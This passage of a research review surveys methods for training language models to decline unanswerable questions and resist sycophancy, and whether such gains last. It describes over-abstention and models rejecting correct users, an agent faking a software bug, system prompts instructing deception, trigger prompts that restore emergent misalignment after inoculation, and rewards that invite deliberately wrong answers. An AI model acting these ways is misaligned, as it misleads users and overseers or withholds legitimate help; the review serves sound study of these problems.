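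The same calculation gives a better result for TruthRL's reward. On the training dataset, about 8% of the answers the model gave up had been correct, compared with 41% if it had declined at random. On BioASQ the figures were 30% and 56%, and on ARC 55% and 82%. These are net figures, and because training also changes some answers, they make the model's choices look better than they were, most of all on the training dataset. The model could therefore still identify some of the questions it was likely to get wrong in new subjects, but it did so less reliably the further the test was from the training data, and it lost 17 points of accuracy on BioASQ and 10 on ARC. This over-abstention is similar to the problem of teaching a model to reject users who are right.

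KARL is meant to correct this by making the reward depend on the question. If at least one of the sampled answers is correct, the question counts as within the model's knowledge, and declining gets the same penalty as a wrong answer. If none is correct, declining earns +1. In the first stage, half the data uses a reward for correct answers only, which lets the model improve before it becomes cautious. When Gao and colleagues used that reward for all the data in the first stage, the model lost the habit of declining and never recovered it.

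On the new subjects, KARL kept correct answers within 4 points of the untrained model and cut wrong answers by 7 to 34 points. Part of this comes from better answering. Llama trained only for accuracy reached 66.0% on BioASQ, so KARL's 57.7% includes a loss of about 8 points to caution. KARL also gives more wrong answers than training with TruthRL's reward on all four sets, partly because of how it defines knowledge. If a model attempts a question eight times with a 20% chance of success each time, at least one answer will be right 83% of the time. When that happens, training discourages declining, even though most of the answers are wrong.

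The same models also attempted the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. TruthRL's reward made Llama decline 28% of these tasks and lowered its accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, its accuracy was 62.5%.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, changed the reason for declining as well as the subject. They trained on 656 factual questions and tested on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises, missing information or no settled answer. Their method leaves the three-way reward alone but adjusts how strongly training encourages declining, by adding

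1 − 2 × (correct answers ÷ attempted answers)

to the normalised score of each "I don't know" in a group. If one of six attempts is right, declining gets a bonus of 0.67, and if all are right, it gets a penalty of 1.

TIAR had a better combined score for declining than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets and better accuracy on 11 of 24, as one would expect if the two methods were equally good. Their average accuracy was about the same (72.6% and 72.7%), and each result comes from a single training run. The comparison did not include the untrained model, so it cannot show how much of the declining came from training. R-Tuning did about as well as TruthRL here when the starting model was Qwen3-8B, so its failure on ARC probably depended partly on the starting model and the data.

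### Agents that search before answering

A model that can search the web or a document collection may be able to answer a question after a few searches that it cannot answer from memory, but declining at once is always less work. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia for questions that require combining several facts. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and declining a fixed reward. When that reward was 0.05, declining should have earned more than answering only if the chance of being right was below 5%, but the model declined 99.9% of questions.

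Rewarding the model for declining worked better when the researchers first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of successful searching. A fixed reward of 0.2 then produced 48.8% correct and 27.3% wrong answers, compared with 55.2% and 43.6% with no reward for declining. The researchers also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data. When these made up 30% of the data, the model declined 52% of the test questions without the initial fine-tuning and 2% with it, so this method gives a developer little control.

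Their own method, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question. They estimate in advance how often the model gets the question right, p, and set the reward for declining to 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A second term lowers the reward whenever the model declines more often than expected. With γ = 1, declining earns more expected reward than answering when p is below 50%. With γ = 0.2, the best value they found, the threshold is about 25%. At that setting the prepared model gave 52.9% correct and 27.9% wrong answers. It made about as many errors as with the fixed reward of 0.2, but its accuracy was 4 points higher. Compared with no reward for declining, accuracy fell by 2.3 points and errors fell by nearly 16. This is one of the better trade-offs in this literature, but the training questions came from the training portions of benchmark datasets. The test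 therefore shows that the model recognises unpromising searches on new questions of a familiar kind, but not that it would do so in a new field.

### Leaving the decision outside the model

If the model's own decision to decline is so unstable, a separate program could decide instead. The model would answer every question, the program would estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and the system would withhold answers whose estimate fell below a threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked whether abstention training does anything that this simpler arrangement cannot.

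Their comparison holds the share of questions answered constant, since a model that answers fewer questions will usually look more accurate. They then split the error rate among the given answers into its sources:

error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question, and c is the share of questions the trained model answers. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Training corrects a net 4 answers, and the trained model declines 30 questions, 24 of which the original model would have got wrong. The trained model then makes 12 errors in 70 answers, or 17%, which matches the formula.

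G_dis measures how well a system chooses which questions to decline, and G_ans measures how much its answering improves. Across three models and three datasets, TruthRL's G_dis averaged 84.3%. Selecting the untrained model's answers by the probability it assigned to their words gave only 59.5%. A better confidence estimate, which samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning and treats disagreement as doubt, gave 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from answering better. On this evidence, abstention training adds little to a model's ability to identify questions it can't answer, beyond what a good outside estimate can already extract from the untrained version.

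The researchers therefore trained models for accuracy alone and added the step that selects which questions to answer afterwards, a method they call TAPS. The selection step uses a probe for correct answers, fitted after the accuracy training. When TAPS answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of the advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length. TAPS was 0.3 points worse on the two older models. Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points before any selection. Because the threshold for answering is outside the model, a developer can make the system stricter or more lenient without retraining.

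Che and colleagues reach a related solution from their analysis of collapse. Their model must answer every question during training and must also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is smallest on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. The weight α must be greater than 1, because otherwise the model can gain by getting hard questions wrong on purpose and reporting low confidence. With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of its easy questions to answering about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% and 94%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's activations with a trained probe, so the result does not show that the model can state its confidence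 in words.

Neither study tested a new subject area. Che and colleagues tested on short factual questions like those they had trained on, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested each model on new questions from the dataset it was trained on. The probe also needs answers already marked right or wrong. A developer who moves such a system from general knowledge to medicine can easily reset the threshold, but would first have to check that the probe still distinguishes right medical answers from wrong ones.

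## Better judgement or merely more disagreement

Abstention training can lower a model's error rate by making it decline more questions of every kind, and training against sycophancy has a similar weakness. A model's flip rate falls if it gets better at telling baseless objections from good ones, but also if it gives way less often to everyone, including users who are right. The flip rate counts only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, so it can't be used to tell which change occurred.

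### Two models with the same flip rate

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a user disputes every answer. The user proposes an unsupported wrong answer when the model is right, and the right answer with evidence when the model is wrong. The untrained model gives up 30 of its 60 correct answers, a flip rate of 50%, and accepts 32 of the 40 corrections. Two training methods, A and B, both lower the flip rate to 20%.

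| Model | Correct answers given up (of 60) | Corrections accepted (of 40) | Correct at the end (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| Method A | 12 | 30 | 78 |
| Method B | 12 | 10 | 58 |

A and B score equally well on a flip-rate test, and much better than the untrained model. But after talking to these users, B ends up with fewer correct answers than the untrained model. At these rates, B improves on the untrained model only if the user is wrong in more than about 65% of disputes.

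A simple way to compare the models is to subtract the flip rate from the updating rate (the share of wrong answers a model corrects when given evidence). A model that gave way equally often whether the user was right or wrong would score zero. The untrained model scores 30 points, A scores 55 and B scores 5.

### Pressure and evidence measured separately

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both rates in four open models. In each two-turn test conversation, the model first answers a question without help. If it is right, the user pressures it by naming a wrong answer and asking "Are you sure?" If it is wrong, the next message gives a reference note supporting the right answer. In a second version of this evidence test, the user presents the same note as a personal view, beginning with "I think".

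The questions came from TruthfulQA, PopQA (obscure people and places), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics problems). The strength of the evidence varies widely. In AQuA the note is a complete worked solution, while in TruthfulQA it is a short Wikipedia extract from which the model may have to work out the answer.

Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure, averaged over the four datasets, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers after seeing the note. Llama 3.2 3B gave up 73.6% of its correct answers, Gemma 3 4B 49.9% and Qwen3-8B 17.1%. All four models updated 7 to 15 points less often when the user presented the note as a personal view.

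Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train each model in three ways. One dataset taught the model to keep a correct answer under pressure, another taught it to change a wrong answer after seeing evidence, and a third combined the two. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the two one-sided versions of Llama 3.1 8B on new questions from the same datasets. A decrease is better in the flip-rate column, and an increase is better in the other two.

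| Training data | Dataset | Flip rate | Updating, reference note | Updating, note as user's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep answer under pressure | TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| | PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| | AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Change answer after evidence | TruthfulQA | +20.7 | +7.8 | +7.7 |
| | PopQA | −26.4 | +11.5 | +18.8 |
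| | EX-FEVER | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| | AQuA | +11.7 | +15.0 | −3.0 |

Training Llama to resist pressure lowered its flip rate by at least 25 points on every dataset, but on EX-FEVER the model also corrected its mistakes far less often. Ma and colleagues published starting rates only for the half of the data that supplied the training examples, 91% for flips and 80% for corrections. If the test questions started at similar rates, the trained model still gave in to baseless pressure more than half the time but accepted a reference note only about a quarter of the time.

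Every training example of resisting pressure starts from a correct first answer, so a model can do perfectly on these examples by repeating its first answer whatever the user says. The examples of updating all start from a wrong answer, so it can do perfectly on those by always changing its answer. Training on the updating examples did raise the flip rate on three of the four datasets.

The EX-FEVER results probably overstate how much judgement was lost. Each question has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right, whether or not the model read the note. A model that used to change its answer after almost any message would have scored well on updating for that reason alone. But AQuA has five options, and Llama's updating fell there too, by 53 points when the user presented the solution as a personal view. On PopQA, where the model writes its own answer, updating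 improved.

In Gemma and the two Llama models, training against pressure lowered the flip rate in all 12 tests, and at least one of the two updating rates fell in 9 of them. Some of these changes were small, such as the 3-point drop on TruthfulQA, which is about two questions. Similarly, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone reduced updating in 9 of the 13 tests where the flip rate fell.

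### Users who are right but offer no evidence

A user may also give the right answer without any support. Beigi and colleagues tested this in their evaluation of SMART, which trains the reasoning that leads to an answer. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered wrongly, they added a hesitant remark from the user, "I think the answer is [correct answer]" and "I am not sure". The table shows the share of these suggestions that the models accepted and the models' accuracy when the user supplied wrong information.

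| Method | Mistral 7B, correct despite a wrong claim | Mistral 7B, accepted a right answer | Qwen2.5 7B, correct despite a wrong claim | Qwen2.5 7B, accepted a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | – | 11.5 | – |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 9.3 | 60.9 | 7.5 | 73.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data | 23.8 | 27.4 | 21.6 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 31.4 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| SMART | 42.6 | 64.8 | 50.3 | 79.6 |

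Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data made the models somewhat better at resisting wrong claims from users, but they then rejected most correct claims too. One would expect this from data that teaches a model to ignore the user's opinion. Ignoring it does no harm when the model knows the answer, but the models had got these questions wrong. Consistency training also teaches a model to ignore the user's suggestion, so it has the same weakness in principle.

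With the step-by-step prompt, models accepted most suggestions, right or wrong. SMART was the only method that did well on both measures. Beigi and colleagues did not report acceptance rates for the untreated models, so the table shows which methods reject right answers more often, but not how much of this the training caused. The step-by-step prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the high rates with it suggest that the untreated models accepted most suggestions too.

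It is debatable whether rejecting a hesitant guess is a fault. Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an update by the support the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. By that standard, an unsupported guess deserves little weight even when it happens to be right. A model does well on Beigi and colleagues' test if it recognises a correct answer it failed to produce on its own, which is useful but different from weighing evidence.

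### Resisting users and resisting textbooks

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models that resist users resist reliable sources too. They attributed the same claim either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool. In half of the cases the model's first answer was right and the claim was wrong, and in the other half it was the reverse.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it would look far better on a sycophancy test. But it also adopted the reliable source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The two open models in the study, from the Llama and Qwen families, showed the same relation between the two rates.

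Some of Opus 5's resistance may be justified, because these averages include cases where the textbook was wrong and the model already had the right answer. But Shapira and colleagues report that Opus 5 was also less likely to change its answer when a change was warranted.

They then tried two remedies that need no training: system prompts warning against sycophancy and, for the open models, steering. The prompts mentioned only the user, yet the models also became less likely to follow reliable sources. The drop in sycophancy and the drop in following reliable sources were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

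These models can treat sources differently. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually switched to the professor's. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. But the remedies reduced the influence of both the user and the source.

### Shared components inside the model

Ma and colleagues examined the internals of their four models to find out why the two behaviours change together. They scored each neuron and each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) by its effect on the odds of the right answer against a wrong one when the second message arrived. They listed the 50 most important neurons for yielding to pressure and the 50 most important for updating on evidence. On TruthfulQA the two lists shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model.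 The models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two random lists would almost never share even one. The corresponding lists of attention heads shared 26 to 35 of 50.

The researchers also computed a steering direction for each behaviour by averaging how the second message changed the model's activations. The similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all 16 combinations of model and dataset, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

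This comparison probably overstates how much the two directions share. Both measure the difference between having a second message and having none, so they include whatever any second message does to the model. Subtracting the effect of a neutral message would have removed that part. Yao and colleagues used such a message, "Please give your final answer", in their experiments.

Shapira and colleagues' pruning experiment is better evidence because it changed the model and measured the result. Removing weights tied to sycophancy also weakened useful corrections. The researchers measured how far a claim shifted the log-odds of the claimed answer, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the answer's probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, pruning weakened useful corrections more than sycophancy, cutting the shift towards a reliable source's correct answer by 53% and the shift towards the user's wrong answer by 35%.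 In Qwen2.5 7B, it cut them by 25% and 42% respectively. The pruned models could still learn new labels from examples in the prompt, which suggests that they hadn't stopped using context altogether.

If the two behaviours overlap only in part, it might be possible to act on the part that is unique to one of them. Ma and colleagues tried this with steering. They took the yielding direction y and removed the part that points along the updating direction u:

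y′ = y − [(y · u) / (u · u)] × u.

They did the same to u, and compared the original and separated directions in 36 settings that varied the model, the place in the network and the goal. They counted a setting as selective if the flip rate did not rise and both updating rates improved. Five settings were selective with the original directions and 10 with the separated ones.

The gain is modest and may be partly due to chance. Ma and colleagues tested steering only on TruthfulQA, using 120 questions. Llama 3.1's best setting lowered its flip rate by 9.4 percentage points and raised the two updating rates by 4.5 and 1.5 points, or about five, three and one questions respectively. Gemma's best result came from the original direction, without the separation.

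### How firmly the model held its answer

Yao and colleagues object to flip rates for a related reason, which is that an answer flips only if the push from the user's claim is at least as large as the gap, the lead that the model's own answer started with. They calculate the gap as

gap = log p(model's answer) − log p(user's answer).

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the user's answer 20%, a gap of 1.25 in log probability. Another gives them 98% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. If the user's claim shifts both gaps by 2 toward the user's answer, the first model switches answers and the second doesn't. The second model would score better on a sycophancy test without being any better at judging what the user said.

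A large gap also makes wrong answers harder to correct. The released models in their study gave their own answers a median probability of 0.89 to 1 on MMLU, but answered only 57% to 71% of the questions correctly. If the second model's answer is wrong, a user who names the right answer with a push of 2 can't change it either.

Yao and colleagues therefore compare models at equal firmness. They sort the questions a model answers correctly into five groups by the size of the gap, then measure the push and the flip rate in each group. They found that firmness protects an answer less in conversation. Post-trained models switched to a wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew when the user named it before the question, and on 61% to 100% when the user named it after the model had answered. OLMo 2 changed even its firmest answers every time, while Qwen2.5 changed about a quarter of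 its own. A model that gives up firm and loose answers equally often is complying with the user rather than weighing the claim against its own confidence.

This argument also limits what the other studies can show. Ma and colleagues' two rates both count changed answers, so training that made a model firmer without changing how it weighs evidence would lower both. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that firmness might also explain part of the difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Their tests of remedies within one model are less open to this objection, although a prompt that warns against sycophancy could also make a model firmer. Yao and colleagues' own evidence is limited too, because they read only the probabilities of the answer letters, mostly in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and did not test models that reason before answering.

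### Training with users who are right and users who are wrong

One-sided training data could explain these findings. If the users in the data are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, a model cannot do well by always agreeing or always disagreeing, so it has to use what the user says. Ma and colleagues' combined training data is a partial test of this idea. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, again as changes in percentage points, were as follows.

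| Dataset | Flip rate | Updating, reference note | Updating, note as user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, adding the examples of updating eliminated the loss of about 50 points in updating, and the flip rate still fell by 26 points, compared with 33 when the model trained only against pressure. On TruthfulQA and PopQA, all three measures improved by more than 10 points. On AQuA, however, the model became more likely to give in to pressure. Across the four models, all three measures improved in 9 of 16 tests.

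The combined data was unbalanced, and for Llama 3.1 it contained 336 pairs about resisting pressure and 875 about accepting evidence. Pressure also always followed a correct answer and a reference note always followed a wrong one, so a model could learn to ignore objections and accept notes without judging either. Ma and colleagues did not test false or conflicting evidence, so a model that accepted every note would have a perfect updating rate. To rule out this shortcut, the data would need both right and wrong claims, each with and without support, including notes that are false.

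The training failed on Qwen3-8B, which resisted pressure well from the start. Training it only against pressure raised its flip rate on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. The largest increase, on PopQA, roughly quadrupled a rate of about 6%. With the combined data, the flip rate still rose on three datasets and hardly changed on the fourth. DPO may be part of the problem, because supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers lowered Qwen's flip rate slightly on three datasets and raised it only on AQuA. In Irpan and colleagues' study, DPO also made Gemini 2.5 Flash, another initially resistant model, follow users' wrong suggestions more often.

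SMART's results show that a model can become better at resisting wrong claims and still accept most right ones, at least among small models that began by giving in to nearly everyone. Yao and colleagues found that some models kept firm answers when met with a bare objection and some gave a credible source more weight than a discredited one, although none had every property they wanted. Neither one-sided nor combined DPO data has worked well for models that already resist pressure. A developer who trains such a model further should measure its updating rate and flip rate before and after.

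## Whether the effects last

Most of the tests described so far took place soon after training, in conversations of one or two turns, with no instruction that favoured the old behaviour. Once an assistant is deployed, an improvement can wear off during a long conversation in which the user keeps arguing, disappear when a company building on the model adds instructions that invite the old behaviour, or be lost when developers train the model again for the next release. Researchers have studied all three problems, but seldom on models that had been through targeted training.

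### Long conversations

A model with a low flip rate after one objection may still give way by the end of a long argument. If a model had an independent 5% chance of giving way to each objection, it would give way at least once in 23% of conversations with five objections and 64% of those with twenty. In real conversations the chances are not independent, because the model's earlier replies are part of the text it responds to, so researchers have to measure the effect directly.

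*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong et al., 2025) introduces SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations. In 100 of them, the model defends an assigned position in a debate while the user keeps repeating the same objection. In the other 400, the user presses either a false premise or a stereotype. A judge model labels every reply. The main score, Turn of Flip, is the turn in which the model first abandons its position.

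Ordinary assistants do badly on this test. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) gives average flip rates of 33.8% for debates, 65.9% for false premises and 76.4% for stereotypes. The debate average covers 10 models, and the other two averages each cover 17. The models include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and most are now old.

Like the simple flip rate, SYCON-Bench rewards a model that never changes its mind. The user in the benchmark never gives a valid reason to change position, so such a model gets a perfect score, according to *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark. The judge labels each reply separately, so it can miss a model that concedes a little more each time without switching sides. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) adds that the main sycophancy benchmarks each fix the number of turns, the wording of the objection and whether the user names another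 answer, choices that may affect the score.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied a modified SYCON-Bench to models after targeted training. Their reward needs no answer key. The model writes 64 responses to each true/false question, and each response includes an answer and an estimate of how many people would answer "true". An answer then earns

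log(share of the responses that gave this answer ÷ share that the responses predicted).

Suppose the user favours "false", and the responses all predict that 45% of them will answer "true", but 60% do. Each "true" answer earns log(60/45), or about 0.29, and each "false" answer loses about 0.32. A second term rewards accurate predictions. This scoring is meant to give no extra reward for answers copied from the user, because they are common but also expected.

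On 100 single-turn questions, this training lowered the share of SmolLM3 3B's answers that changed with the user's opinion from 23% to 4%. For longer conversations, the researchers rewrote SYCON-Bench so that the model chose between two answers at every turn, then trained on some of the items and tested on others. SmolLM3 held its position for 0.79 more turns out of five, Phi-3 mini for 1.04 more and Gemma 3 4B for 0.62 more. The gains for Llama 3.2 3B (0.28) and Qwen3 4B (0.18) were small enough to be due to chance.

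Some of this gain may come from the model giving the same answer regardless of the question. The rewritten debates test only whether the model repeats its first answer, and the correct answer to every stereotype question is "false". A model that always gave the same answer would score the maximum of 5 in both settings and about 2.5 on false premises, for an overall score of about 4 out of 5. Phi-3 reached the maximum in both settings early in training and scored 2.96 on false premises, only slightly above what a constant answer would score.

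The training conversations also had the same length and format as the test conversations, so the study gives some evidence that a model can learn to hold out for five turns in a format it was trained on. The results don't show whether the effect of training on single exchanges would last for five or twenty turns, which a developer who trains that way would need to know.

### Changes to the system prompt

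A trained behaviour can also depend on the exact instructions used in training. Mytsyk and colleagues compared four methods on SmolLM3 under two system prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a true/false answer, and the longer one also asked for the estimate of other people's answers. Their own method used the longer prompt in training, and the other three used the plain one. Before training, the user's opinion changed about 23% of the answers under the plain prompt and 26% under the longer one. The table gives these rates after training, in percent, and the change in accuracy under pressure, in percentage points.

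| Method | Answers changed, plain prompt | Accuracy, plain prompt | Answers changed, longer prompt | Accuracy, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without answer key | 4.0 | +13 | 7.0 | +20 |
| Synthetic data | 1.0 | +22 | 2.0 | +22 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3.0 | +19 | 19.0 | −12 |
| SMART | 17.2 | 0 | 16.2 | +14 |

Pinpoint tuning trains only the attention heads that seem responsible for sycophancy. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) introduced the method, which raised the truthfulness of Llama 2 13B's answers from 18.9% to 86.7% with very little change to the model's other behaviour. When Mytsyk and colleagues tested it, it worked well under the prompt used in training, but most of the gain disappeared when the prompt also asked for a number. Wei and colleagues' method, supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data, worked equally well under both prompts.

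These figures come from 100 questions and one training run per method. The researchers also counted answers in the wrong format as errors, so some of pinpoint tuning's loss of accuracy may be a formatting problem. Neither prompt encouraged the model to agree with the user, which would be a harder test.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately ties an unwanted behaviour to an instruction. Tan and colleagues (2025) and Wichers and colleagues (2025) introduced it in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. It is meant for training data that teaches both something useful and something unwanted. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the target answers unchanged, and removes the instruction after training. Because the instruction already makes those answers more likely, there is less pressure during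 training to change how the model behaves without it.

In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, the training signal favoured replies that were both playful and brief, while the inoculation prompt asked for only one of the two. In the successful case, the model became almost as playful as after ordinary training but hardly any briefer. Prompts that had a stronger effect on the untrained model tended to protect better against the trait they asked for, but a prompt that was too strong could push the trait below its starting level.

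However, some prompts can still bring out the behaviour. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the training data included the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models behaved normally under ordinary system prompts. But the instruction "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back, and system prompts that merely mentioned writing insecure or secure code also did so to some degree.

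Dubiński and colleagues measured the same problem in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). One of their experiments used training data that can make a model claim to be Hitler. The inoculation prompt asked for answers a well-known twentieth-century person might have given. None of the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but 90% did when the inoculation prompt was restored. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 11% to 2% without a system prompt, but rose to 13% under some of the other prompts.

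*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when its activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted this effect better than similarity in wording. Measuring it could help developers choose which prompts to test, since a harmless-looking prompt can also act as a trigger. Developers could also train against the trigger. The method in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt back and trains the model to reply as it does without it.

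### Counterfactual reflection training

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that a model's silent reasoning uses internal representations of things it could say. If so, changing what the model would say when asked to reflect on a situation should also change how it behaves in that situation without being asked to reflect.

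To test this, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks. They stopped each attempt at a random point and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model then wrote a short reflection. Its prompt included 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave. The researchers removed the principles and trained the model only on the reflections. The training data never included corrected versions of the model's earlier actions.

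They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one, and the model had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents it as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-play scenarios, the system prompt contained a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win more business. The deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mainly because the model more often refused the instruction and told the user about it.

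The role-play test is some evidence that the improvement can persist when an instruction invites the bad behaviour. But it covers deception when a system prompt instructs the model to deceive, and the bug reports check whether a model admits a fabrication already in the transcript. Neither measures sycophancy or how often the model makes up facts.

### Two remedies on the same arithmetic task

An experiment in a 2026 forum post compared both methods on sycophancy in Qwen3-8B. Like Africa and Mani, the researchers fine-tuned the model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's answer was always right. In the test, the user gave wrong answers, such as 61 for the greatest common divisor of 1,260 and 1,140, which is 60.

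Ordinary fine-tuning on this data made the model agree with 52.23% of the wrong answers. The researchers used inoculation to prevent this habit. They used the same data but told the model during training to praise the user and agree whether or not the answer was correct, then removed the instruction. They used counterfactual reflection training to repair the habit, training the already sycophantic model on reflections about what should matter in the exchange.

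They then gave both models the system prompt "Always agree with the user." The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Agreed with wrong users | Disputed correct users | Agreed with wrong users when told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 13.2 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.23 | – | – |
| Inoculation | 5.19 | 14.7 | 97.4 |
| Reflection training | 1.78 | 54.3 | 37.4 |

Reflection training did slightly better than inoculation on the usual measure of sycophancy, but it also made the model dispute more than half of the correct answers. The model agreed with 42.7% of correct users and 1.8% of wrong ones after reflection training, compared with 85.2% and 5.2% after inoculation. Measured by the difference between these rates, which was 41 points for reflection training and 80 for inoculation, inoculation preserved the model's judgement much better.

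When the models were instructed to agree, the ranking reversed. The inoculated model's rate rose from 11.9% to 97.4%, and the other model's rose from 0% to 37.4%. These starting rates differ from those in the table because they come from a separate run of the test. Steering the models' activations towards sycophancy also affected the inoculated model more. The researchers conclude that inoculation works like a gate that a short instruction can open, and that reflection training changes the model more broadly.

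That conclusion calls for caution. A model that disputes most users, whether or not they are right, will probably also agree less when told to agree, so its lower rate may reflect overcorrection more than lasting improvement. Also, a model that agrees when explicitly told to is partly being obedient. Comparing both models with the untrained one under the same instruction would help separate obedience from a leftover habit of agreeing, but the post does not include this comparison.

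The researchers acknowledge that the experiment is small. It used one model, one random seed, one arithmetic task and a memory-saving form of fine-tuning, and it was published as a forum post without peer review. Its most useful result is that two models with similar sycophancy scores can respond very differently to one sentence in the system prompt. Developers can easily check for this by repeating their sycophancy test with an instruction that invites agreement.

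### Further training

To test whether an improvement survives further training, researchers would train a model against sycophancy or fabrication, fine-tune it on unrelated data, and repeat the original test. Few studies have done this directly. Most of the evidence concerns related questions, such as whether further training reduces the honesty a model learned in ordinary post-training.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The model became much less likely to say that a question had no answer. When they then trained it with R-Tuning's method for teaching abstention, its honesty score recovered sharply within 60 training steps. They infer that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to express its limits but not its knowledge of them.

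Their results also show why a quick recovery may be misleading. On questions about concepts that do not exist, the combined score for declining (F1) was 35.5 after the HotpotQA training and 68.3 after the abstention training. But if half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything scores about 67. The recovered model mostly declined more questions of both kinds, and the gap between how often it declined unanswerable and answerable questions narrowed from 13.8 to 8.9 points.

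A more selective repair gave better results. Shi and colleagues identified neurons that mattered for honesty but mattered little for the new task, reset them to their values before the fine-tuning, and adjusted them to work with the rest of the network. This widened the gap to 35.8 points, and accuracy on the new task barely changed (30.3% compared with 30.65%). The method requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning.

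Further training can also add sycophancy by accident. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on divisor problems of the same kind. The model got better at arithmetic but also began to confirm false claims, most often in mathematics but also about capital cities and medicine. Adding examples in which the assistant rejected wrong claims about capitals did not reliably prevent this, and giving those examples enough weight to prevent it harmed the model's arithmetic. Only corrective examples about divisors protected the model on divisor questions. The results varied widely between runs, but suggest that a small corrective dataset may not protect a model from later training that rewards agreement on another subject.

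Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, tested a harsher case, where someone deliberately tries to restore a behaviour. They used unlearning, which trains a model to make certain text less probable, on five kinds of content, including sycophantic replies. They then fine-tuned the model for ten passes over similar examples not used in the unlearning, and measured how probable the unwanted answers had become on a third set of examples.

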